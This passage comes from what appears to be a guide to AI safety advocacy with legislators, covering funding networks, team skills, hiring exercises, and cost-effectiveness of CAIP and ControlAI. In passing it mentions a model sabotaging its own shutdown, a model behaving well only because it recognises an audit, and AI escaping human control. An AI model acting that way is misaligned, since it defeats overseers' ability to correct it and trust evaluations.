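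Anthropic would have to obey the laws that Public First supports, so it isn't simply paying for weaker rules, but it might still prefer rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Staff who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to win favourable rules will notice the connection. An advocate who works with Public First should mention Anthropic's role before the office finds out about it, and bring an ally with no stake in an AI company.

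Anthropic doesn't fund every campaign for restrictions. Another group, Guardrails Alliance, opposed Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. That was far less than either side spent on Bores, and the money may not have decided the race.

The election also produced possible allies whom neither network created. By Stan's count, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, said after the results that the new Democratic majority must make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority.

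People who oppose a data centre because of its electricity use may want different things from AI safety groups, even when they have a common opponent. Moving the building to another county would satisfy the neighbours but wouldn't affect the models inside it. Both groups might still support a public register of large data centres, with their owners and power use. Residents would learn what a company planned to build, and the government would have part of the list that Green-Lowe said it would need in an emergency.

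## Skills and staffing of a government relations team

Allies can fill some gaps in a small group's knowledge, but they won't do its everyday work with legislators, officials and their staff, which people in Washington call government relations. This work takes several skills, each of which matters most for a different task.

| Skill | What goes wrong without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI accurately | An office repeats a claim that someone can easily disprove | Torres's leave-behind gave the wrong figure for a model sabotaging its own shutdown |
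| Knowing legislative procedure | The request goes to someone who can't carry it out | Torres's leave-behind also asked members to direct two federal departments, which no member can do alone |
| Drafting law | An interested office has nothing to work from | Staff asked Akash for a draft of his licensing proposal, and he didn't have one |
| Building relationships | Nobody is ready to help when an opportunity comes | Green-Lowe says advocates had no network to promote a policy in spring 2023 |
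| Reading political interests | The request costs a member more than the advocate realises | Green-Lowe found that raising a ban on superintelligence research tended to end meetings quickly |
| Handling the press | Other people describe the proposal first, and get it wrong | An online article credited CAIP's bill to three senators who hadn't sponsored it |

These are single cases, and the missing skill was rarely the only problem. Offices might have disliked a ban no matter how well CAIP understood their interests.

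Advocates can learn a lot about legislators' political interests before a meeting. Green-Lowe gives the example of Senator Chuck Grassley, who champions whistleblowers and might want to protect those at AI companies. Another example is Senator Josh Hawley, who distrusts large technology companies and might want to audit them. Both senators sponsored bills along those lines in 2025. Comparing AI to global warming or COVID can put Republicans off, and Green-Lowe found that about four hours of training per person was enough to stop well-meaning colleagues from doing so.

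### Two common gaps

An experienced lobbyist can memorise a good answer to "Can't the company just switch it off?" It is harder to answer a staffer who then asks how an auditor could tell whether a model was behaving well only because it had recognised the audit. Some of the legislators most involved in AI have the training to ask such questions. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, and Lieu has a degree in computer science.

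In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, recalls government officials asking him whether Anthropic's Mythos model was just hype after it drew attention in 2026. He told them that Anthropic was very good at marketing and the raw capabilities were somewhat inflated, but the underlying trend was real. A lobbyist who didn't know the field would have struggled to judge how much of the officials' skepticism to concede.

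AI specialists tend to make the opposite mistakes. They may know what an audit should test but not which committee would handle the bill. They may also, like Akash, write 20 pages when one would have been more useful to staff. Researchers are used to readers who come looking for their work, but Green-Lowe points out that recommendations on an organisation's website seldom reach policymakers. He challenges anyone who has spent four weeks on a paper to spend another eight hours getting it to someone with the authority to act on it.

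CAIP began with four volunteers who had no political experience. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, lists three staff, including a legislative director, and mentions many volunteers and outside advisers. By 2025 it had ten people. Green-Lowe spent all of 2024 building that team, hiring one or two people at a time and writing the applicant tests himself. But a former employee wrote that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and ended up short of technical expertise. Two of the founding team also left early.

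### Charm or practice?

Advocates disagree about whether someone without natural charm can learn the job. The forum reader who tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 says he did badly because he was socially inept, and he tells others to visit before moving so that people there can judge their charisma. Another commenter in the same discussion says the work takes a sense of humour close to a successful comedian's.

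Some of García Martínez's colleagues at ControlAI trained in science or engineering and have done technical research, and she says they are excellent at informing lawmakers. She compares briefing to tennis, where reading a champion's memoir and queuing for Wimbledon have not stopped her from missing half her serves. She also distrusts polished delivery, because Parliament is full of people trying to influence lawmakers and anyone can sound confident. She would rather work with someone who knows the details, makes clear how certain they are, and admits when a question is outside their field.

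Neither account is a fair test. The man from 2018 was explaining his own failure, when few offices had reason to care about AI. García Martínez was praising colleagues whom ControlAI had chosen. But ControlAI has persuaded many lawmakers, and there is no comparable evidence that unusual charm is necessary. Charm probably matters most when an advocate has to interest strangers in an obscure subject, and AI is no longer obscure. It should also matter less if Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, because those legislators need accurate, timely memos more than good company.

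Good manners are essential. Green-Lowe thinks an advocate who stays calm, asks questions and listens will at least avoid doing harm, although he thinks the best advocates are extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers. Full-time staff have an advantage because they get more practice. Someone who makes only two pitches in a session of Congress can't learn much from them, and it isn't worth buying that person a database of congressional contacts or an office near the Capitol.

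### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe estimated in 2025 that AI governance in the US employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He argued that advocates should outnumber researchers.

He worked from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in communications or government relations as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors, technical AI researchers and people who opposed any regulation. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and CAIP's own ten staff, who he expected would soon need other jobs.

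Those last two choices don't change the picture much. If all ten CAIP staff count as advocates, the ratio falls:

202.5 ÷ 65.75 = 3.1

If Epoch's staff count as researchers and CAIP's stay out, it rises:

224.5 ÷ 55.75 = 4.0

The reliance on job titles is a bigger weakness, because a policy analyst who drafts bills and explains them to congressional staff would probably count as a researcher. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which brings the ratio to just under three. But the one-tenth figure is a guess, and he kept his list of names private, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeats his figure a year later without a new count. Both men ran organisations that do advocacy, so they had a stake in the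 result.

Green-Lowe argues that the ratio should be reversed because policy research changes what AI companies do mainly by making advocates more effective, so it achieves little when there are few advocates to use it. Similarly, a full-time surveyor makes sense for a crew of 1,000 builders but not for a crew of two.

A simple formula captures this. Suppose each researcher makes every advocate 1 per cent more effective. With 56 advocates and 202 researchers, the field achieves as much as 169 advocates with no research:

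56 × (1 + 2.02) = 169

If the same 258 people became 179 advocates and 79 researchers, they would achieve nearly twice as much:

179 × (1 + 0.79) = 320

At 1 per cent, no other split does better. If each researcher helped more, the best split would move closer to half and half, but advocates would always outnumber researchers.

The argument depends on whether the formula is accurate. It assumes that research has an effect only through these advocates, but agency officials and AI companies read research too. It also assumes that the 179th advocate achieves as much as the first, although only a limited number of congressional staff work on AI and the extra advocates would soon be visiting the same people. It further assumes that researchers can change jobs without losing anything. Green-Lowe accepts that many of them lack the temperament for advocacy, but thinks even a slow and clumsy start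 would be worthwhile.

Research also supplies policy proposals. In the discussion of Akash's trip, one reader described someone who had been gaining influence in government but gave up because people working on AI governance had almost nothing to propose that the federal government do. Another reader replied that most published proposals were still headings such as "licensing", far from the text of a bill. If both were right, the field was mainly short of people who could draft legislation. Green-Lowe would give 10 or 20 per cent of the field's jobs to drafting, polling and legal surveys, but his count of jobs has no separate category for them.

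García Martínez calls research a necessary first step and uses a lot of it in her briefings. She agrees that advocacy urgently needs more resources, but doesn't particularly emphasize the ratio. She also quotes Green-Lowe's report that in December 2024 at least five congressional offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers, a gap that advocates can explain without new research.

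Poor advocacy can do more harm than poor research, which usually goes unread. An advocate can tie AI policy to one party or win a bad law that Congress never repeals. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire by encouraging people to race ahead or found new AI companies. The head of CeSIA replies that AI policy is already partisan and that advocates now have clear proposals. He is right about the proposals, but poor advocacy can still make AI policy more partisan.

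The risk that advocates will do harm is a good reason to choose and train them carefully, but it doesn't show that the field needs more researchers. While so many legislative offices lack basic facts, a group with money for one more salary should probably hire an advocate rather than a researcher. The evidence for any particular ratio of advocates to researchers is much weaker. The head of CeSIA suggests one advocate per researcher, or perhaps three, but only as a rough estimate.

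### Expertise inside legislatures

Advocates have so much to explain partly because Congress abolished its own source of technical advice. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and closed in the 1990s. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, oversaw it. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team to take on some of this work, and the team has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the team "better than nothing". Germany kept its equivalent office, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

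The old American office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it on AI. Transformer reports one estimate that a modern replacement might cost closer to $100 million. Its staff would check claims from both advocates and companies, so a safety group that trusts its own evidence should want such an office.

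### Fellowships and their critics

Outside organisations supply some of the missing expertise. TechCongress puts technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in new technologies in Congress and federal agencies. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that promotes the use of science in policy, has also placed fellows in agencies.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, instead trains people who already have government jobs. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship takes mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who directs its AI policy work, says technical talent is scarce, especially on the right. Staff come to him knowing only that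 their boss wants to do something on AI. These trainees already understand procedure, whereas a technologist on a fellowship has to learn it and may leave soon afterwards.

Whoever pays for a fellow may gain influence over the office. Transformer reports criticism that these fellowships too often have links to the technology industry, and donors worried about AI safety have faced a similar complaint. In 2023 POLITICO reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for work on catastrophic AI risks, was funding Horizon fellows in congressional offices. A donor can have influence without instructing fellows if it funds people who already share its concerns, and the office may then mistake their priorities for neutral expertise. The trials by Camp and colleagues add to this worry because they offer some evidence that legislators trust a colleague's information more than a lobbyist's.

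Kosar replies that privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially if they persuade technically skilled people to stay in government. Without them, offices would depend even more on briefings from companies. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Until Congress does, offices can reduce the risk by disclosing who pays their fellows and keeping those fellows away from decisions that affect the funder. Advocates shouldn't treat a friendly fellow as part of their own team. The fellow works for the legislator, and if the office starts to doubt that, it will stop trusting both the fellow and the advocates.

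### Training advocates

BlueDot Impact runs an introductory course on AI policy. For more advanced training, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* could name only Horizon, the Talos Network, MATS and ML4Good, and said that MATS took about ten people at a time. The head of CeSIA, who founded ML4Good, says that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, though some of them would presumably have done so anyway.

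People who know AI policy can't necessarily explain it to an impatient aide. Green-Lowe wanted training like debate coaching, but far less adversarial, in which people practise on listeners who are neither technical nor already convinced. Volunteers can run this practice for each other in an evening. A new advocate can then take notes at a few real meetings before leading one. The head of CeSIA recommends pairing technical people with colleagues who know the institutions, which also lets each learn from the other.

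### A hiring test

Three exercises based on the work itself take less than three hours and show more than a CV does.

One interview exercise is a 20-minute mock briefing. The interviewer plays a legislative assistant who has used chatbots but knows little else about AI. She asks a common technical question, then a harder one about the candidate's answer, and finally one that nobody can answer, such as what year superintelligence will arrive. A good candidate admits that nobody knows and still makes a specific request before time runs out.

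Next, the candidate gets 90 minutes to turn a 20-page paper into a one-page memo for the same assistant. The interviewer chooses a paper with a striking figure in its summary and an important qualification to that figure deep in the text. The memo should include the qualification or leave the figure out.

For the last half-hour, the candidate looks for the weakness in a clause:

> A developer shall report a serious incident to the Department within 72 hours of discovering it.

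A company that doesn't monitor its models may never discover anything, and so never has to report. The problem is realistic, since OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face breach. The candidate might write:

> Strike "of discovering it" and insert "of the time when it discovered the incident or reasonably should have discovered it".

A very good candidate will also ask who decides whether an incident is "serious".

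Two interviewers should score each exercise separately before comparing notes. Candidates don't have to do well on all three, because a strong briefer who can't draft may suit a team that already has a lawyer. The exercises can't show whether congressional staff will keep returning a candidate's calls, so the group should also ask people who have dealt with the candidate in earlier jobs.

Experienced lobbyists can be hard to attract. Green-Lowe found that many have families and mortgages and avoid new organisations that can't promise them several years' pay. A professional recruiter can widen the search, for a fee of about 20 per cent of the new employee's salary.

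### A team of four

With four people, every skill can have one person who leads on it and another who can cover. This is one way to divide the work:

| Team member | Leads on | Can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Former congressional aide | Procedure, relationships | Drafting, political interests |
| AI specialist | Explaining AI | Press |
| Legislative lawyer | Drafting | Procedure |
| Campaigner | Political interests, press | Explaining AI, relationships |

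The aide and the AI specialist would go to most meetings together. If each spends three hours on a meeting, including preparation, travel and follow-up, 50 meetings a quarter would take:

50 × 2 × 3 = 300 hours

Four people working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks have 1,920 hours, so meetings at about CAIP's average rate would use less than a sixth of the team's time. The team would spend the rest on memos, draft laws, allies and the press. Green-Lowe advises groups to balance the parties among their staff, so if the aide worked for a Democrat, the campaigner could be a Republican. Each can then tell the other when a phrase sounds partisan.

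The campaigner's job may conflict with the aide's. *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) contrasts public work, such as press coverage and open letters, with quiet work inside ministers' offices and international bodies. Officials who welcome a discreet expert may be less receptive if the expert's colleague has just criticised them in the press. A small team may have to choose one approach and leave the other to an allied group.

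A group that can afford only one person should probably hire someone who can explain AI and get on with people, and pay a lawyer when it needs legislation drafted. ControlAI has done something similar, with one employee in Canada and help from a parliamentary lawyer on its UK bill.

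## Measuring results and choosing between tactics

Donors who fund a government relations team will eventually ask what it has achieved. Advocates tend to answer with the number of meetings they have held, because meetings are easy to count and they can always hold more. But donors mostly want a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can count.

### Four levels of result

Consider again a law that would make AI developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. Holding 50 meetings about it is activity. An office asking for the draft, or adding a sentence to its own bill, is a response. Legislative change comes only when the requirement passes. The law reduces risk only if it leads a developer to report something early enough for someone to prevent harm.

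A group can do well at one level and fail at the next. Fifty meetings may produce only compliments, and a reporting law may produce many trivial reports. The later levels matter more, but they take years and depend on many other people. If no disaster happens, it is also impossible to tell whether a law prevented one. Advocates and donors therefore have to judge most of the work by offices' responses, especially those that take effort or carry political risk.

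### Who gets the credit?

Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the bill and a similar American proposal to growing fears of AI systems escaping human control. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) said the bill followed the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Miotti runs ControlAI and had good reason to credit his own group, but in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* he gave much of the credit for politicians' new interest to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had just resigned with a public warning.

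All these explanations could be partly right. ControlAI had a draft and a willing MP, and the breaches gave other MPs a reason to listen. If the bill needed both ControlAI's work and the breaches, ControlAI and a group that publicised the breaches could each claim full credit for it, and a donor who added up their claims would count one bill twice.

Advocates' totals can overlap too. Torchbearer Community says its tools helped send 140,000 messages to lawmakers "along with ControlAI". Andrea reports more than 160,000 messages for ControlAI. Many messages are probably counted in both totals.

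ControlAI also counts public statements about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence by politicians it has already briefed. The briefing must therefore come before the statement, but it may not be what changed the politician's mind. For example, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, mentions ControlAI as part of a broad coalition. He also cites the head of MI5, the AI Security Institute, an international scientific report and the heads of two AI companies. If ControlAI had briefed him beforehand, his article would count even if one of these other sources had persuaded him.

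Advocates can look for better evidence. A dated draft can show that an office had the idea before an incident, as with Lieu's Kill Switch Act. Distinctive wording can also help. Green-Lowe says Tom Kean's letter to AI companies echoed language from CAIP's questionnaire for candidates, though the wording in both could have come from somewhere else. An advocate can also ask a staffer what the office would have done without the group's help, keeping in mind that the staffer may overstate the help to be polite.

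### CAIP's record

CAIP reported 406 congressional meetings and 20 events in just under two years. It also published 122 blog posts and 14 research papers, and counted 46 press appearances. The responses from congressional offices were fewer but are better evidence of its influence. Three offices accepted its edits to bills, three quoted its endorsement in their press releases, and several invited proposals for must-pass bills. None of the edited bills became law, and CAIP closed in 2025 when it ran out of money.

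Green-Lowe put the minimum budget for his ten-person team at $1.6 million a year, or $160,000 each. CAIP averaged about six people over roughly 23 months, which suggests a total cost of:

6 × $160,000 × 23 ÷ 12 ≈ $1.8 million

That is about $4,500 per meeting, or $600,000 per accepted edit. The same money also paid for the rest of CAIP's work, so neither figure is the true cost, but the second helps explain why a donor might hesitate.

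Green-Lowe argues in CAIP's defence that nobody can make Congress act in a particular year, so CAIP was preparing for the next disaster. He cites as precedents the PATRIOT Act, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 financial crisis. If he is right, even an excellent group could easily spend two years without passing anything.

A useful group could fail to get a law passed, as could a useless one, so the lack of a law is little evidence of which sort CAIP was. That has to be judged from how legislative offices responded. Repeated meetings with senior staff, accepted edits and unsolicited invitations all suggest that some offices found CAIP useful. However, the evidence for these responses comes from Green-Lowe's appeal for donations, and he couldn't name the offices that accepted the edits. A large donor could have asked to speak to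 one or two of those offices in confidence.

Green-Lowe says that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, and that finding a new employee took about 80 hours but raising the money for the salary took one hour. In 2025 funding fell by more than half. He lists eight funders who turned CAIP down and says none gave him a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was a good way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that CAIP wasn't worth funding.

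A former employee was more critical of CAIP, and wrote that its staff had disagreed about how to pursue its mission. People who knew the funders told the writer that CAIP's own failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. Funders also worried that a weak group could use up policymakers' patience or make AI a partisan issue. But nobody the writer consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good, and the writer concluded that its impact is unknown.

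That verdict seems right. CAIP's closure is weak evidence either way, because donors lost confidence well before Green-Lowe's plan could have produced results. When he appealed for money, CAIP had about $150,000 in cash and monthly costs of $133,000.

### ControlAI against eight British campaigns

ControlAI's supporters make the stronger claim that its work in Parliament is unusually efficient. lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other British campaigns and concluded that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk from AI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, an ally of ControlAI.

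They measure efficiency by dividing the number of politicians who signed by the years the campaign took and the staff who worked on Parliament. The closest comparison is Zero Hour, a small group that since 2020 has asked MPs and peers to back its Climate and Nature Bill. lgonza's table gives ControlAI about three parliamentary staff and Zero Hour one or two:

ControlAI: 125 ÷ 1.33 years ÷ 3 staff ≈ 31

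Zero Hour with two staff: 246 ÷ 5.5 years ÷ 2 ≈ 22

Zero Hour with one: 246 ÷ 5.5 years ÷ 1 ≈ 45

The post says ControlAI won more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour. By its own figures, that is true only if Zero Hour averaged more than about 1.4 staff. The comparison also includes 32 ControlAI supporters who sit in the devolved legislatures, while all of Zero Hour's are at Westminster. Without those 32, ControlAI's rate falls to 23, near the bottom of Zero Hour's range. Leaving them out is slightly unfair to ControlAI, because its staff spent some of their time on the devolved politicians.

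The claim about speed is better supported. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, or 70 counting only Westminster, compared with 45 for Zero Hour. But Zero Hour's figure is an average over five and a half years, and a new campaign usually recruits the most willing people first. The 2024 election may also have removed some of Zero Hour's supporters. The Conservative Environment Network, another campaign in the comparison, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at that election. A fairer comparison would use Zero Hour's first 16 months.

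Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a 2005 campaign for a climate law, collected MPs' signatures much faster than the post's table implies. The table lists 412 signatures and a duration of three and a half years. But the MPs signed an Early Day Motion, which lapses at the end of the parliamentary session, so the campaign must have collected the signatures in about 18 months. That is roughly 275 a year, nearly three times ControlAI's rate, but only 14 to 27 a year for each of its 10 to 20 parliamentary staff.

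These signatures represent different levels of commitment. mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou* explains that Early Day Motions rarely lead to a debate and work as a petition service for MPs. Zero Hour asks for more, since an MP who backs a bill may have to defend its clauses. lgonza's post rates ControlAI's request as equally demanding, but signing ControlAI's statement doesn't commit anyone to a particular law. Stan reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister in a letter to support Sobel's bill. That letter is closer to what Zero Hour's 246 supporters agreed to.

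The type of politician matters as well. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign got 1,152 local councillors to sign an online pledge in two months, with one to three staff. Calculated the same way, that is a rate of at least 2,300 councillors per staff member per year. The rate is high more because online pledges are easy to sign than because the staff were skilled.

lgonza and the co-author argue that ControlAI had the harder job because its issue was new. Before it started, they found only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. The first few signatures must have been difficult to get. But a new issue also has advantages, because parties have no settled line for an MP to defy and few constituents have complained about it. An MP who backs a climate bill may be criticising their own party's policy. Nobody knows how far to adjust the 31 for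 novelty, or even in which direction.

The comparison is good evidence that three people with no contacts can persuade many politicians to acknowledge the risk publicly. It doesn't show exceptional efficiency, and it leaves out the ministers who write most British laws. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, the AI industry had at least 530 recorded ministerial meetings about AI, while ControlAI had about one. The Big Ask got its law, but it had more than 100 allied organisations and 200,000 people writing letters.

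### Would $50 million buy more?

Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that ControlAI can repeat its British results on a much larger scale. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) They estimate that it has about a 10 per cent chance of securing an international ban with $50 million a year, and about a 30 per cent chance with $500 million.

The smaller budget, about 30 times CAIP's, would pay for about 18 advocates to brief Congress and six to brief state legislatures. ControlAI would also more than triple its British work, build similar teams in the other G7 countries and the EU, and spend $16 million on advertising.

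They think the main obstacle is that politicians haven't heard about the danger, and that ControlAI's method doesn't need rare talent. Each stage is measured by a number, such as the number of signatures or public statements, which a new graduate can learn to raise. Their best example is Canada, where their one employee had no policy experience. They expect each new country to be easier, because politicians there can see who has already signed.

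This would be hardest to do in Congress. To meet all 535 voting members in the planned three to six months, each of the 18 advocates would have to see five to ten members a month. Miotti and colleagues say one employee met 18 members in five months, or 3.6 a month, and lgonza's staffing figures imply only 1.7. If the advocates worked in pairs, as García Martínez usually did, each pair would have to see twice as many. The Canadian employee briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, or 15 a month, so an advocate can hold enough meetings. But members of Congress may not agree to enough of them, and Miotti and colleagues admit that they may end up meeting staff instead.

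They also hope to increase the number of supporters on their mailing list from 180,000 to 2 million in a year. About 2 per cent of subscribers act when ControlAI asks them to contact lawmakers:

2,000,000 × 0.02 = 40,000 messages

That is about 75 for each member of Congress, while an office may get more than a thousand messages a week. ControlAI would therefore concentrate on selected states.

The 10 per cent estimate is much weaker than these figures. Its authors say they produced it "mostly by gut feeling" after considering six conditions, which run from keeping a good internal culture while hiring fast to getting the US and China to join a ban or deterring any country that refuses. If all six are necessary, each needs about a 68 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have been met:

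0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10

At 50 per cent each, the total drops to 1.6 per cent, so the answer is sensitive to small changes in a guess. This doesn't refute the estimate, because almost any plan can look hopeless when it is broken into more steps.

Miotti and colleagues expect less resistance than most campaigns face because almost nobody wants to die. But people can oppose a ban because they doubt that superintelligence would kill everyone, or because they expect a rival country to build it anyway. The industry has also already spent heavily on elections. Miotti and colleagues accept that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages.

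They also claim there is "no danger" that staff with a clear number to increase will fool themselves about their progress. But there is some danger, because an advocate can collect more signatures by approaching the most sympathetic politicians and neglecting the important ones. ControlAI partly guards against this by also counting public statements, which take more commitment.

A donor could fund part of the plan first, such as four more advocates in Washington for a year. That would show whether each could meet as many members of Congress as the first did, and whether those members did anything afterwards. If the number of members met per advocate halved, ControlAI would need a different plan for Congress before it hired another dozen.

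### Comparing the four tactics

The costs below are rough estimates, and a result here means something an office does, unless the table mentions a law.

| Tactic | Purpose | Cost | Time to result | Main failure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Find offices that will act | About six staff hours per meeting | Weeks for a signature, months for more | The advocate mistakes politeness for interest | ControlAI's own count of signatures; one small randomised trial found no gain in co-sponsors |
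| FAQ memo | Let staff answer objections by themselves | A few days, including checking | Days, if the office is already interested | A wrong figure loses the office's trust | Very little; a research sheet added nothing detectable in trials |
| Drafted text | Give a willing office something to use | Hours for an edit, months and a lawyer for a bill | Days for an edit, often years for a law | Nobody sponsors it, or the bill dies | CAIP's three edits, Sobel's bill, and thousands of state bills copied from models |
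| Coalition | Show that a proposal has varied support | Hours for an endorsement, months for a joint position | Months | Members split when the wording changes | A correlation across 4,757 bills in Congress |

The evidence is too uneven to rank the tactics, and they serve different purposes. A group should work next on whatever is keeping the most promising office from acting. If no office is interested, the group should hold more briefings or change its request. If an office wants to act but has nothing to introduce, the group should draft legislation. If the office has a draft but fears the reaction at home, the group should find allies there. A memo takes little enough effort to be worth writing in every case.

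### One year for a team of three

Suppose three people start work in January 2027, when the new Congress begins. One used to work for a member of Congress, one knows AI, and one organises allies. They want the 72-hour reporting rule, either as its own bill or as a clause in someone else's bill.

A small team can't cover all of Congress. Green-Lowe had two lobbyists for 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and found that the lobbyists lost credibility when nobody else was working on policy or building public support. The new team therefore makes one request and targets 120 offices.

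The plan assumes that:

- Each person works 1,800 hours a year and costs $160,000, as at CAIP. With $60,000 for a lawyer and expenses, the budget is $540,000.
- Half the offices agree to a meeting, which takes two people three hours each.
- One office in ten then considers doing something, as Akash found in 2023.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Requesting meetings with 120 offices | 240 |
| 60 first meetings | 360 |
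| 60 follow-up meetings | 360 |
| Memo, draft clause and edits to offices' bills | 1,200 |
| Talks with 20 possible allies | 600 |
| Press work and constituents' calls | 600 |
| Fundraising, management and disclosure reports | 1,080 |
| Kept free for an incident or a sudden vote | 960 |
| **Total** | **5,400** |

The team chooses at random which 60 offices to approach first. It makes exceptions for a few committee offices that can't wait, and leaves them out of any comparison.

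| Months | Main work | Carry on if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Write the clause and memo, and hold about 30 first meetings | An office asks for the text or shares a draft | Change the request before approaching anyone else |
| April–June | Revise the clause with interested offices and recruit allies | An office agrees to sponsor it or add it to a bill | Offer it to state legislators |
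| July–September | Approach the other 60 offices, and arrange calls if a vote has a date | A committee takes up the clause, or a second office backs it | Stop seeking new meetings and work only with existing supporters |
| October–December | Defend the clause in negotiations and ask offices what they would have done without the team | At least one office plans to continue next year | Publish the text, pass contacts to an ally and close |

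The March test rests on simple arithmetic. If one office in ten is really interested, the chance of finding none in 30 meetings is:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 per cent

So 30 failures are probably not bad luck. If only one office in 20 is interested, the chance of 30 failures in a row rises to 21 per cent, so the team would sometimes give up on a request too early. That risk is reasonable when the team can try another request the same month.

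At the end of June, the team compares the 60 offices it approached with the 60 still waiting. If about a tenth of offices would have backed a reporting rule anyway, chance alone could produce a gap of 11 percentage points. Only half of the first 60 had a meeting, so the meetings would need to raise support in those offices by about 22 points for the team to distinguish their effect from chance. But if a dozen of the waiting offices have backed the rule, the team will know that something other than its briefings is winning support. After a major incident, the team should approach the waiting offices at once, even though that ends the comparison.

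The team should also keep $270,000 in reserve, enough to cover six months' costs. If the reserve falls below three months' costs and no new grant is certain, the team should start handing its contacts and drafts to an ally while staff can still make the introductions.

An advocacy group should stop its visits sooner if trusted staff in two or three offices say the visits are making a reporting law harder to pass. Staff are unlikely to volunteer this, so an ally should ask them every few months.
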